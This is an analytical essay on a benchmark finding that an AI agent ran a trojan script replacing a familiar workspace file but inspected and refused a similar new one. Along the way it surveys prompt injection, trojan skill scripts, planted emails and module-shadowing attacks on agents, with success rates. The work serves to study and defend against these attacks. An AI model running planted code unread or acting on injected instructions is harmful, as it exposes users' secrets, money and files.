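# Trust based on file provenance: why an AI agent ran an altered familiar script but inspected a new one

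## Agents, workspaces and what file provenance means

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an AI agent ran a harmful script that had replaced a familiar file, but read and refused a similar script that arrived as a new file. They attribute the difference to whether the file seemed established in the folder where the agent was working.

An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read and write files and run commands. The software around the model, usually called the scaffold and sometimes the harness, supplies the tools, permissions and standing instructions. The agent works in a workspace, a folder that may hold code, notes, settings and instructions. A file's provenance is where it came from, who changed it and when. Programmers have long had to think about the provenance of code they install from strangers. With an agent, the same concern applies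 to files in a person's own folder, because the agent decides for itself which of those files to run.

### How an agent comes to run a script

In an invented example, a small company keeps a script called weekly_report, which adds up the week's sales and writes a summary. A manager asks an agent for this week's figures. The scaffold sends the model that request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request such as "list the files in this folder". The scaffold carries out the call and adds the resulting list, which includes weekly_report, to the text the model receives next. The model then makes a call to open the team's notes, which include an instruction to run that script on Fridays, and another to run it. The scaffold runs the script and returns its output, and the model writes its answer to the manager.

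Real coding agents work similarly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent Codex. At each step, the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness performs it and appends the output to the prompt. For *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent called Ark, whose whole loop takes 18 lines of code, and found the same model-driven loop in Codex and in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent.

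The model's request goes through a permission check before it is executed. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer can approve some tools in advance, block others or require approval for everything. A rule can also cover a family of commands, such as every command that starts with "npm", a standard tool for JavaScript projects. Such a rule matches the text of the command without examining the code that the command will run.

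### Running a file without reading it

In the invented case, the model never saw the script's code. It had the script's name from a listing, a sentence from the notes and, after running it, some output. Reading a file and running it are separate tool calls, and running it requires only its location.

Some products do this by design. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes folders that each hold a skill file, with instructions for a kind of task, and sometimes scripts. When the instructions mention a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the model's context, the text the model can see. The design is meant to spare the model from processing the script's code. Anthropic also advises auditing every file in a skill and treating the addition of a skill like installing software, so a person has to inspect the scripts in advance.

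Ordinary coding work follows the same order. In the example in Anthropic's guide to the loop, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests, and the agent runs the project's tests before opening the two relevant files.

When scaffolds require a model to read a file, they require it before editing. Valente added an instruction for the model in Ark to read every file before modifying it, after noticing that it sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, which made the changes more likely to fail. Ark's tool for running tests has no such requirement. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for the coding agent Claude Code says that Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must read a file before editing it, while newer models may skip the read if it would not have needed a permission prompt. The reference describes time limits, output limits and permissions for shell commands, but no requirement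 to read a script before running it. That makes sense if the purpose is to prevent botched edits, which tend to be noticed, whereas a script usually runs without problems even if the model hasn't read it.

It is harder to say how often agents run code they have not read. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 recorded agent runs, with file reading and test running as separate categories. On a shared set of 110 programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task. About 30% of these, or roughly four, were reads, in projects that may have hundreds of files. Many reads are also partial. Claude Opus 5 used a command that prints a chosen range of lines for 57.7% of its reads, compared with 6.9% for Opus 4.6. The study does not check whether an agent had read each file before running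 it, so it gives no direct rate.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) comes closer. It tested coding agents in projects that contained planted harmful content. When the task was to run tests, agents read that content in 72.3% of cases. The attack succeeded in 44.7% of all test-running cases, and in 51.3% of those where the agent had read the content. If these percentages count the same runs, the attack succeeded after the agent read the content in about 37% of all runs (51.3% of 72.3%), and without the agent reading it in another 7 to 8%. The same calculation for tasks that asked the agent to prepare a software environment gives about 7% without reading. So agents do sometimes run harmful code unread, but most of the successful attacks came after the agent had read the content, which means that reading alone doesn't guarantee safety.

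### Four questions about trust

To say that an agent trusted a script can blur four questions:

- Who wrote the file?
- Has it changed since someone last checked it?
- Are its present contents safe to run?
- Has someone authorised this particular use?

Suppose Maria wrote the report script two years ago. On Thursday her colleague Tom edits it to include a new sales region in the totals. Tom means no harm. On Friday the agent runs the script as usual.

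Knowing who wrote a script is little help in judging whether it is safe to run. Maria's name is still at the top of the file, although some of the lines are now Tom's. Even if Tom is honest, he could have made a mistake that overwrites last week's summary with the new one. Authorship is even harder to establish in a folder where agents work. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, list the ways an agent's text files can change: a person edits them directly or asks the agent to, the agent edits them unprompted, or another program with sufficient privileges does. They conclude that a once trustworthy agent needs a fresh evaluation as its files change.

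Whether a file has changed does not establish whether it is safe. Tom's edit is an improvement, and an agent that refused every altered file would produce no report that Friday. An unchanged script may have had a fault from the start, or it may load code from somewhere else. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become compromised if its external dependencies change over time. This can happen without any change to the skill's own files.

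Reading a script and the files it uses helps a lot in judging whether that version is safe, but it doesn't show whether running it is permitted. Even a sound script is the wrong one to run on last year's closed accounts if it would overwrite the final figures.

The manager's instruction to run the report on Fridays predates Tom's edit. It clearly permits the run, but the manager has never seen the new lines. The company has to decide whether a standing permission should cover an altered script, and it probably won't have thought about it.

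### Recorded and apparent provenance

Recorded provenance is evidence that a system saved at the time a file changed or someone vouched for it. A program such as Git keeps a version history, which holds each saved version with a name, a date and the lines that changed. A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly these contents.

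A file's apparent provenance is what its name, its location and mentions of it elsewhere suggest about where it came from. One example is the line in the team's notes about running weekly_report on Fridays. The line refers to the script by name, so it applies to whatever the file with that name contains at the time.

Neither kind of record proves that a file is safe. If an intruder takes over Tom's account, the version history will list the intruder's edit as Tom's, and anyone with a stolen key can produce valid signatures. But a record can reveal that a supposedly settled script changed yesterday, which a familiar name can't do because replacing a file's contents doesn't change its name, its location or any mentions of it. A familiar name is therefore weak evidence about who wrote a file and no evidence about what it now contains.

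An agent sees a file's apparent provenance with almost no extra work. Every folder listing includes names, and for skills Anthropic's software loads only a name and a short description at the start of a session, about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. Checking a record of the file's history takes a separate command. Badertdinov and Golubev count Git commands that display changes separately. These made up 0.7% of actions for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at the lowest reasoning setting and 2.2% at the highest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in a plainer scaffold, the share reached 11.4%. Many of these commands were probably agents reviewing their own work, because two thirds of the Opus runs at the highest setting included one after the last edit. The tasks were ordinary programming jobs, so the figures reflect the agents' usual habits and may not apply to an agent that has some reason for suspicion.

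### Hashes, attacks and the check-to-use gap

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives, for practical purposes, a different one. An integrity check detects changes by comparing a file with its baseline, a hash or copy that someone recorded earlier. Such a check would flag both Tom's edit on Friday and a hostile edit, without distinguishing between them. If someone records the baseline after a harmful change, the harmful version will pass every time.

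Leshin and colleagues propose a scheme that separates detecting an edit from judging it. One agent requests an assessment of the edits to another agent's skill files. Hashes would tie each assessment to the exact versions before and after an edit, while a statistical model that doesn't use the hashes scores what the edit did. In a test on 68 pairs of files, the model was right 91.2% of the time about whether an edit made a skill more or less likely to seek out sensitive data.

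Prompt injection is adversarial text that someone places in material an agent reads, in order to change what the agent does. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the attacker cannot alter the model, its system prompt or the scaffold, but can plant content in one channel that the agent uses in normal work: a skill file, an email or a web page. The researchers group their altered scripts with the skill-file attacks, although harmful code, unlike injected text, can work without the model reading it. The code takes effect when the computer runs it, and an attacker would prefer that no model read it.

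A supply-chain attack compromises something the victim already relies on, such as a code library or an update service, so that harmful code arrives under a trusted name. Wei and colleagues compare the replaced script to such an attack. The two are similar in that both exploit a trusted name, but a script in a workspace may not have come from an outside supplier.

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking something and using it, during which it can change. Security texts call the flaw "time-of-check to time-of-use". An agent opens such a gap whenever it reads a file. Bolin explains that Codex adds each result to the end of the prompt and leaves the earlier text unchanged. If Tom saves an edit a minute after the model reads the script, the old version stays in the prompt. The problem can be worse in Ark, whose instructions tell the model to reuse an earlier read instead of repeating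 it. Valente passes on the results of only the four most recent steps, along with a list of files already read, so after a few more steps the model may have a script's name but none of its text.

Anthropic's Claude Code reduces the risk of a model editing a file based on an outdated reading. If the file has changed since the model last read it, Claude Code applies an edit only where the passage to be replaced still matches the current contents exactly and unambiguously, and it notes in the result that the file has other changes. Otherwise, the model has to read the file again. A command to run a script, however, gives only the script's location, and the computer runs whatever is there at that moment.

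## The ClawSafety test of an altered script and a new one

The two scripts come from ClawSafety, a much larger set of tests that Wei and colleagues built to measure how often adversarial content leads a personal agent to do harm during ordinary office work. Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that attracted millions of users within weeks in early 2026. People run it on their own computers and can connect it to their files, email accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, so they can lose money or data if the agent makes a bad decision.

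### How the tests worked

The 120 cases cover five kinds of work: software engineering, corporate finance, clinic administration, legal work and DevOps (running a company's servers and software releases). For each, the researchers invented a workplace with four or five colleagues and 50 to 60 files. The software engineer's folder, for example, holds an application with 25 source files, a database, exported chat messages, old emails and meeting notes.

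In each case the adversarial content reaches the agent through one of three channels: a skill file, an email that seems to come from a trusted colleague, or a web page that the agent opens for its task. Each combination of profession and channel has eight cases. About three of the eight are attempts to get secrets into a document, such as a report or a draft email. One or two are attempts to change important files by having the agent run a trojan script, which appears to do a legitimate job but also does something harmful. The rest are attempts to make the agent accept a false payment destination or recipient, send credentials to an outsider, or delete files.

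A full conversation has 64 turns, each a user message followed by the agent's work on it. The user asks general questions for the first 20 turns, then has the agent read files, review code and check settings in turns 21 to 45. By then, the agent has read most of the workspace. It encounters the adversarial content in turns 46 to 48, while processing email or comparing sources. In the last 16 turns, the user asks for summaries, drafts and checklists, any of which could contain a secret.

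Each run took place on a fresh virtual machine that intercepted anything the agent tried to send outside. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent fully completed the harmful action. The researchers ran each case three times per model and reported the majority outcome.

Majority reporting makes a model's behaviour look more consistent than it is. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least twice in three attempts is 3p² − 2p³. An attack that works 20% of the time therefore counts as a success about 10% of the time, and one that works 80% of the time counts as a success about 90% of the time. A result of 0% can also include cases in which the attack worked once.

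### Results by model and channel

Wei and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw and also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other scaffolds. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Scaffold | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 |
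| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 77.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 82.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 45.8 |

On OpenClaw, attacks through skill files worked best against every model and attacks through web pages worked worst. The researchers attribute this order to trust. They say agents treat skill files as operating procedures, judge an email by its sender, and prefer their local files to a web page that contradicts them. That is plausible, but the actions requested of the agent also differed across the three channels, so trust in the source may not explain the whole gap.

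Sonnet's figures on OpenClaw correspond to 22 successful attacks out of 40 through skill files, 18 out of 40 through email and 8 out of 40 through web pages. With so few cases, its true rate for skill files could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. The difference of four between skill files and email could easily be due to chance, but the difference of 14 between skill files and web pages probably isn't.

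These rates don't estimate how often an agent would come to harm in everyday use, because the researchers revised their attacks over many rounds, learning from the designs that failed. They did much of the testing for these revisions against Sonnet 4.6, which makes its rate, still the lowest of the five, more notable.

The breakdown by type of harm is more useful for understanding the two scripts. Sonnet completed 65% of the attacks that aimed to expose data. It completed none of those that aimed to forward credentials or destroy files, while GPT-5.1 completed 60 to 63% of them. On changes to configuration files, the category that includes the trojan scripts, Sonnet's rate was 30 to 35%, compared with 55 to 70% for the other models. The researchers credit Sonnet's habits of following a script's imports (the other code files it loads) and checking the state of the workspace after running something.

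Sonnet resisted most attempts to change files in this way. The category has only 15 to 30 cases, one or two for each profession and channel. A success rate of 30 to 35% would mean roughly five to ten successful attempts, and the script that replaced a familiar file seems to be one of them.

According to the appendix, Sonnet refused throughout development to delete or overwrite production files, the files a business relies on in live use, whatever reason it was given. Yet the benchmark describes its file-change attacks as trojan scripts that overwrite production files, and some of these attacks succeeded. Both can be true if Sonnet refuses only when it recognises what it is being asked to do. A request to overwrite the payment settings is easy to recognise, but the model has to look inside a routine script to see that running it would have the same effect.

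### The scaffold comparison and the missing runs

The last two rows of the table help show whether a result from OpenClaw would hold elsewhere. Nanobot is a lightweight agent framework with similar tools. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's version of the OpenClaw environment, with added limits on network access and on which files the agent can reach. Sonnet's overall rate was 40.0% on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot. On Nanobot, email attacks succeeded more often than skill-file attacks. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and scaffold.

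NemoClaw's extra restrictions did not lower the attack success rate. One likely reason is that the benchmark counts an attack as successful once a secret appears in a draft email. Limiting network access can stop the agent from sending the draft, but not from writing it.

A more basic problem is that the percentages do not fit the benchmark as the paper describes it. With 40 cases in a channel, each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 33.3% or 58.3% is impossible. All six channel figures for the alternative scaffolds fit 24 cases, with 12, 15 and 8 successes on Nanobot and 14, 14 and 5 on NemoClaw. Eight cases from each of three professions would make 24, though the paper does not mention a reduced set.

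A set of 24 cases explains the percentages better than a count of single trials. If the researchers had counted single trials for these scaffolds instead of majority outcomes, each channel would have 120 trials. The percentages would fit that number too, but only if all six success counts were multiples of five, which would be quite a coincidence.

It also changes the total number of runs. Five models with 120 cases and three trials per case make 1,800 runs. Two more scaffolds with 72 cases each would add 432, for a total of 2,232. The paper reports 2,520, which matches seven full sets of 120 cases. That may have been the planned total, or some runs may be missing from the results table.

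If the alternative scaffolds did face a smaller set, the comparison with OpenClaw is unreliable. The researchers found the DevOps cases nearly twice as exploitable as the legal ones, so leaving out two professions could change the overall rate even if the scaffold had no effect. On Nanobot, email succeeded 15 times and skill files 12 times, so the reversal there rests on a difference of three cases. The overall gap of 8.6 points could easily be due to chance with samples of 120 and 72. Scaffolds probably do matter, since they supply the model's tools and instructions, but these figures are weak evidence of how much.

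The researchers averaged all seven rows of the table, which counts Sonnet three times, and got 69.4% for skill files, 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. For the five models on OpenClaw alone, the averages are 75.5%, 60.5% and 43.0%.

Other details are also inconsistent. The appendix names GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the models evaluated, but the paper gives no results for either. The paper also reports about 100,000 model calls, or around 40 per run. A 64-turn conversation needs at least 64 calls, so many conversations must have been shorter, or one of the totals is wrong. These discrepancies do not directly concern the two scripts, but they make it hard to tell from the published numbers exactly which tests were run.

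### What happened with the two scripts

Wei and colleagues describe the two cases briefly in the main text and in more detail in two appendices. Both cases use the skill-file channel, with adversarial material that directed Sonnet 4.6 to run a trojan script.

In one case, the trojan replaced a script that the workspace already used. Meeting notes, compliance documents and a to-do list referred to it by name. Sonnet ran it "without re-inspection", and the attack succeeded.

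In the other case, the trojan was a new file. Sonnet read its source code, traced its imports and refused to run it. The researchers write that Sonnet still "always caught" the new script when they placed it in the workspace in advance and had several documents refer to it. They say it worked out what the code would do and was not just reacting to suspicious comments. In the explanation they quote, Sonnet objected that the script would write out a full report, "including all API tokens in plaintext". API tokens are keys that let one program use another service, so anyone who could open the report could have used them.

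The researchers' explanation is that Sonnet trusted the altered script because it seemed established. The extra test with the new script counts against the simplest form of this explanation, in which a mention in any document is enough. If a line like the one about weekly_report in the team's notes were enough by itself, Sonnet should also have run the new script, which had several mentions.

It is unclear what made the altered script familiar. The compliance documents and to-do list that mentioned it may have carried more weight than the documents that mentioned the new script. The references to it may also have been older, or may have described it as part of a routine. The paper does not reproduce the references to either script, so readers cannot compare how well established the two names were.

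Altering an existing script also requires a more capable attacker than adding a new one. In the benchmark's general description, someone attacking through the skill channel adds a malicious skill file to the agent's folder. To alter a script, the attacker has to overwrite a file the user already has. That could happen in a shared folder or through a colleague's compromised account, but an attacker with that access may have other ways to do damage. The result matters most where an attacker can change a file but needs the agent to run it.

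### How much the comparison can show

The pair shows that, at least once, Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw ran a harmful script under an established name, even though it had shown in a similar case that it could read and refuse one. How often this happens cannot be determined from the comparison, because Wei and colleagues give no separate success rate for either script. They write that they tested the two designs over multiple iterations but do not say how many, and they report the comparison for only one model and one scaffold.

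The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. If each script went through the benchmark's standard three trials, the published contrast could mean that Sonnet ran the altered script all three times and the new one never. It could also mean that Sonnet ran the altered script twice and the new one once, because majority reporting gives the same result for both patterns. The second pattern would be almost no evidence of a difference. The phrase "always caught" suggests that the results for the new script were uniform, but the researchers make no matching statement about the altered one. Even a perfect split would be modest evidence, because if three of the six runs were going to fail regardless of the script's name, all three would fall on the altered script by chance one time in 20.

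The contents of the scripts differed too. The researchers call them "structurally similar", but the code could still have differed in what it did and how visibly it did it. According to Sonnet's explanation, the script it refused openly wrote out secrets. Sonnet was also very strict about credentials, since it never completed a credential-forwarding attack in the main results. The paper does not specify what harm the altered script did. If the harm was less conspicuous, Sonnet might have run that script even after reading it.

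The scripts' contents can explain why Sonnet refused the new script after reading it, but not why it opened that file and left the other closed, because a model cannot react to code it has not seen. That difference must come from something visible without opening the files, such as the name, the location, the references or the wording of the instruction to run the script, unless Sonnet had already read both scripts earlier in the conversation and one of them had made it wary. This is a real possibility, since it had read most of the workspace by turn 45.

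A better-controlled test would put identical harmful code under an established name and a new one, with the same number and kind of references to each. It would also include harmless scripts, because without them we can't tell whether Sonnet reads new scripts as a rule or had a particular reason to read this one. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers ran a comparison of this kind with three web pages, keeping the delivery, styling and target data the same and varying only the wording of the adversarial message. They report nothing similar for the scripts.

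The way the researchers developed their attacks may have widened the gap. They kept revising designs that failed, and they list the new script among the lessons from that process. The paper does not give dates for the two designs, but if the altered script came from a later round, it may have benefited from improvements unrelated to its name.

### When the script was replaced

Sonnet probably hadn't inspected the script before, although the word "re-inspection" implies that it had. Wei and colleagues report that, for each case, the test software unpacked the workspace, added the adversarial content and then started the conversation. If the altered script was added this way, it was already in place before the first message, and Sonnet never saw the original.

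Sonnet had no memory of a safe version of the script and no experience of running it without trouble, so the script was familiar only in that its name fitted the surrounding documents.

The researchers knew which script was a replacement and which was an addition because they had prepared the workspace. But Sonnet, at least when the new script was in place from the start, found both files already there and both mentioned in documents. It might have been able to tell them apart by a version history or the files' dates, but the paper does not mention that it looked at either. The researchers' term "file provenance" therefore probably describes only where the files appeared to come from.

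The published description fits more than one course of events. The simplest is that Sonnet skipped the altered script while reading the workspace and later ran it unread. If so, Sonnet never inspected the script at all, rather than failing to "re-inspect" it, and reading it once might have stopped the attack.

Sonnet may instead have read the harmful version between turns 21 and 45, seen nothing wrong and relied on that reading later. Trust in a familiar name would then only partly explain why it ran the script, because it had looked at the code and missed the problem. Reading the code again might not have helped. An integrity check against a baseline from earlier in the conversation would not have helped either, since the file had not changed in the meantime.

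Or the researchers may have replaced the file partway through, after Sonnet had read the original. This would be a true check-to-use gap, and a hash from the earlier reading would have revealed the change. The paper places the agent's encounter with adversarial content in turns 46 to 48, which is some reason to consider this possibility. But the description of the setup suggests that the altered file was in the folder from the beginning, and the agent could still have first encountered it at turn 46.

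The researchers recorded every tool call in every run, so they could tell which of these accounts is right by checking which files Sonnet opened before it ran the altered script. The paper does not list those files.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Another study of OpenClaw, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that agents generally inspect new scripts. It tested skills that contained harmful code. Most of the models ran skill scripts without examining them, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4 occasionally read one and refused. In the study's example, a newly installed skill looks up information about internet addresses. Its written instructions contain nothing harmful, but its script also deletes the agent's workspace. When a user asks for a lookup, the agent runs the script, returns the answer and sees no sign that anything else has happened.

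The skill in that example was new, so novelty alone did not prompt most models to inspect it. Sonnet 4.6 may be more careful than those models. The file's role may also matter. A script inside an installed skill comes with instructions to run it, and some products, including Anthropic's, are designed for the agent to run such scripts without loading their code. An agent may therefore trust a new file without inspecting it if the file is part of something the user chose to install. That would fit the idea that agents respond to a file's apparent place in the workspace, but "new" and "familiar" would then be poor labels for what they respond to.

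The project page by Wei and colleagues gives commands for downloading the benchmark from GitHub and running it, either in full or for one profession and channel at a time. Neither the page nor the paper includes the two scripts' code, the number of attempts with each, or the recorded tool calls. No later version of the paper with a success rate for the two scripts appears to be public, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of the pair or a replication on newer models.

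## Possible reasons the familiar script was not read

Wei and colleagues inferred from Sonnet's behaviour that it trusted the altered script because the file seemed established. They did not examine the model's internals, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Asking the model would not settle the matter either, because a model's assessment of a source can differ from how it uses that source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models sets of web pages that repeated a claim but all depended on one weak source. When asked directly about the sourcing, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly flagged 97 of 100 such claims, but in its ordinary answers it presented 72 of the 100 as established fact.

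Several explanations fit the published facts, and more than one could be true. Sonnet may have responded to the script's name, the documents that mentioned it or how well it suited the task. It may have skipped reading the script to save effort. The two scripts may also have differed in some way that affected Sonnet's behavior, or the contrast may be due to chance.

### The name and the documents that mention it

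If Sonnet treated a familiar filename as evidence that a script was safe, it should read the same code less often under that name than under an unfamiliar one, with the rest of the workspace unchanged.

The closest test in ClawSafety concerns people's names. The researchers used eight DevOps cases, each of which tried to get Sonnet to output five planted test secrets. All 40 secrets leaked when the workspace contained named colleagues, and 19 leaked when the researchers replaced the names with role titles such as "the incident commander". They conclude that Sonnet checks whether a sender matches someone it knows from the workspace.

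This is good evidence that familiar names can matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of file provenance. The test changed who seemed to be making a request, and it measured leaked secrets, not whether Sonnet opened a script. Role titles may also have made the whole workspace seem less real. The 40 secrets came from only eight cases, so they aren't 40 independent results.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to look for security flaws in identical code, attributed to either a prestigious author or a junior one. The attribution shifted verdicts by an average of 18.4% on the paper's measure, and the result of an earlier scan shifted them by 23.5%. Some models were more suspicious of the prestigious author. Reassuring text doesn't always work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in code had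 no significant effect on frontier models. In all these tests, the models were given the code. A reputation that softens a model's judgement of code might also make it less likely to open a file, but these tests didn't measure that.

Mentions of the script in official-looking documents could have separately contributed to the agent not reading it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that Claude Code and Codex give the model a project's instruction file as instructions to follow, while the model sees existing code only when it opens a file. The documents that mentioned the altered script in ClawSafety may influence the agent less than an instruction file would.

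Mentions were not enough to make Sonnet skip reading the new script, but without them it might have read the altered script too.

Two other ClawSafety results show how much agents rely on local files. ClawSafety tested 12 versions of web pages that displayed altered values, and all 12 failed because the agents used the values in their own files instead. Agents also compared a false payment detail from a single email with other sources and rejected it, but they accepted one when five local sources agreed on it.

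These results concern which of several values is true. The agent had to read the sources to compare them, which is almost the opposite of running a script without reading it.

Sonnet may also give too much weight to agreement. In one test by Jiao and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 53 of 100 claims when the pages shared one origin and 62 of 100 when they had two independent origins, with only the citation links differing between the paired sets of pages. If it treats workspace documents similarly, three mentions copied from one old note could count for nearly as much as three separate endorsements. This is a guess, because the test used factual claims rather than files to run.

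### Fit with the task and saving effort

Wei and colleagues found that attacks worked better when they added something to a document the agent was already writing than when they asked for a new action. In one comparison, an email from the treasurer, who was directly responsible for the payment, succeeded, but one from the more senior chief financial officer failed. The chief financial officer's email also made a broader request, so rank was not the only difference.

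The established script may have seemed more relevant as well as more familiar, because it was on the to-do list and the new script probably looked like an extra step. A test could separate familiarity from relevance by making the new script the obvious tool for the job and the established one irrelevant.

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on finance, consulting and legal tasks. In some cases, the user asked the agent to run the task's helper script, which an attacker had replaced. In others, the user asked it to run a general-purpose script that the attacker had supplied. Among attacks that needed information from the agent's work, the replaced helpers succeeded 81% of the time on average and the general scripts 73%. Against Anthropic's Opus 5, the most resistant model, 4 of 15 replaced helpers and 1 of 30 general scripts succeeded.

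The difference is consistent with trust based on file provenance, but the helpers were also more relevant to the task. Most of the models would run either kind of script, including unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues ran each case only once per model, so the variation between runs is unknown.

When the planted files' names and text used words from the task, the success rate rose from 60% to 75% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, rose by five points for two other models and fell by five for a fourth. Each model had 20 cases, so five points is one case. An accompanying text file that directed the agent to the script seems to have mattered more. Removing it cut successes from 9 of 15 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 4 to 1 for Kimi K3, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had no successes with or without it.

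The agent may also have skipped reading the script to save effort, since reading takes an extra step and uses up context. If effort matters, agents should skip long or hard-to-read scripts more often. In APEX-Harm, attacks using readable Python code succeeded less often than those using compiled programs, which a model cannot simply open and read. But some agents tried to inspect the compiled programs, failed and ran them anyway, so saving effort doesn't explain those cases. Opus 5 made more checks when it met one type of unknown compiled file.

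Effort alone can't explain why the agent in ClawSafety inspected the new script but not the altered one, unless the altered one was longer or harder to read. If both took about the same effort to read, something else must have made the established script seem safe to skip.

Wei and colleagues also varied conversation length, which might affect how much an agent checks. On eight finance cases, Sonnet's reported attack success rate was 50% at 10 turns, 62.5% at 20, 75% at 40 and 77.5% at 64. The researchers think that in a longer conversation the agent learns more about the team's habits and becomes more likely to follow instructions from trusted sources.

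A simpler possibility is that the longer conversation gave the attack more chances to succeed. The full conversation ends with 16 requests for documents in which secrets could appear, which is more requests than the 10-turn version has in total. Length also affects how many files the agent has read and how much it has to keep track of, so the test can't show which of these differences mattered.

The 77.5% rate also raises doubt, because eight cases cannot produce it. It equals 31 out of 40, so the researchers may have counted five secrets in each case, as they did in the test with names, though they do not state the denominator. If so, the rate measures leaked secrets and has little bearing on whether Sonnet reads scripts.

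### Different contents and chance

If Sonnet had read both scripts earlier in the conversation, it may have noticed the danger in only one. Swapping their contents would test this. If the explanation is right, Sonnet would refuse to run the same code under the other file name.

Reading a file often fails to prevent harm, though. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, a different group (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted a file that Python could load in place of a standard component. The agent inspected the file before any harmful code ran in 80 of 90 trials, but the code still ran in 59 of those 80. In 29 trials, agents explicitly recognised how the file could be loaded, and the code still ran in 10 of those.

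Chance is the easiest explanation to test, because testing it only requires running the same two cases more times. If the difference in how the agent treats the two scripts disappears, the other explanations are unnecessary.

### When skipping established files pays

An agent can reasonably skip reading established files when nobody is trying to exploit that habit. In an invented example, reading a script costs 10 cents in computing and delay, a harmful script does $50,000 of damage, and reading catches 80% of harmful scripts. If one in a million runs of an established script is harmful, reading it before each run prevents an average of 4 cents of damage per run. Over 100,000 runs, an agent that skips the reading saves $10,000 and adds $4,000 in expected damage.

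If one in 1,000 new scripts is harmful, reading each new script prevents an average of $40 of damage for the same 10 cents. It would then make sense for an agent to read new scripts and skip established ones.

In general, reading pays when

c < p × d × L,

where c is the cost of reading, p the probability that the script is harmful, d the chance that reading catches the harm and L the loss. With these numbers, the break-even probability is one in 400,000. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of agents, in which a check costs the same whether or not there is an error to find. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds the option of not acting at all, which can be better than paying for a check if little depends on the action.

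Nothing in ClawSafety shows that Sonnet makes such a calculation. Training that rewards finishing tasks quickly could produce a habit with the same effect.

The calculation fails once an attacker can choose which file to alter. The one-in-a-million figure describes a period when harm from established scripts was mostly accidental. An attacker who knows that the agent reads new scripts and skips old ones will alter an old one. If this happens in one of every 10,000 runs of established scripts, reading them prevents an average of $4 of damage per run, 40 times the cost of reading. The attacker can also pick the script that would do the most damage, which raises L.

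p depends partly on the agent's own habits, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed property of established files. Past experience gives little warning, because the rate may rise only after attackers learn what the agent doesn't inspect. Skipping inspection could still be worthwhile if attacks stayed rarer than the break-even rate. To know whether they would, the owner would have to estimate how easily an attacker could alter a file, which a long record of harmless runs doesn't show.

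### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A controlled experiment would put the same script, with identical contents, in otherwise matching workspaces. The user would make the same request to run it each time. The researchers would then vary four features:

| Feature | Familiar version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Looks like the workspace's routine scripts | Looks unfamiliar |
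| File age | Dates and version history go back two years | File appeared this week |
| Document mentions | Notes and a to-do list refer to it | No document refers to it |
| Earlier reading | Agent opened a harmless original earlier | Agent has never opened it |

An agent may also rely on what it remembers from reading a script earlier. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, and the agent wrongly answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. An agent could similarly assume that a script it had once found harmless was unchanged, whatever the script's name.

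The researchers should change one feature at a time in both the new and familiar versions. Adding a single familiar feature to the new version shows whether that feature is enough to make the agent skip reading. Removing one from the familiar version shows whether the skipping depends on it. Document mentions, for example, might not be enough on their own, even if the skipping depends on them. Including the two original versions, this makes ten versions. Further versions could vary the script's length to test the effort explanation, or its relevance to the request to test task fit.

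For each run, the researchers should record separately whether the agent opened the script, recognised the harm and ran it. Otherwise, they could not tell an agent that never opened the script from one that opened it and missed the harm.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reading rate from 80% to 50% at the 5% significance level, the usual standard, each version needs about 40 runs, or about 400 per model for the ten versions. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 runs per version. The runs should also cover many scripts and workspaces, since a result from one script might not apply to others.

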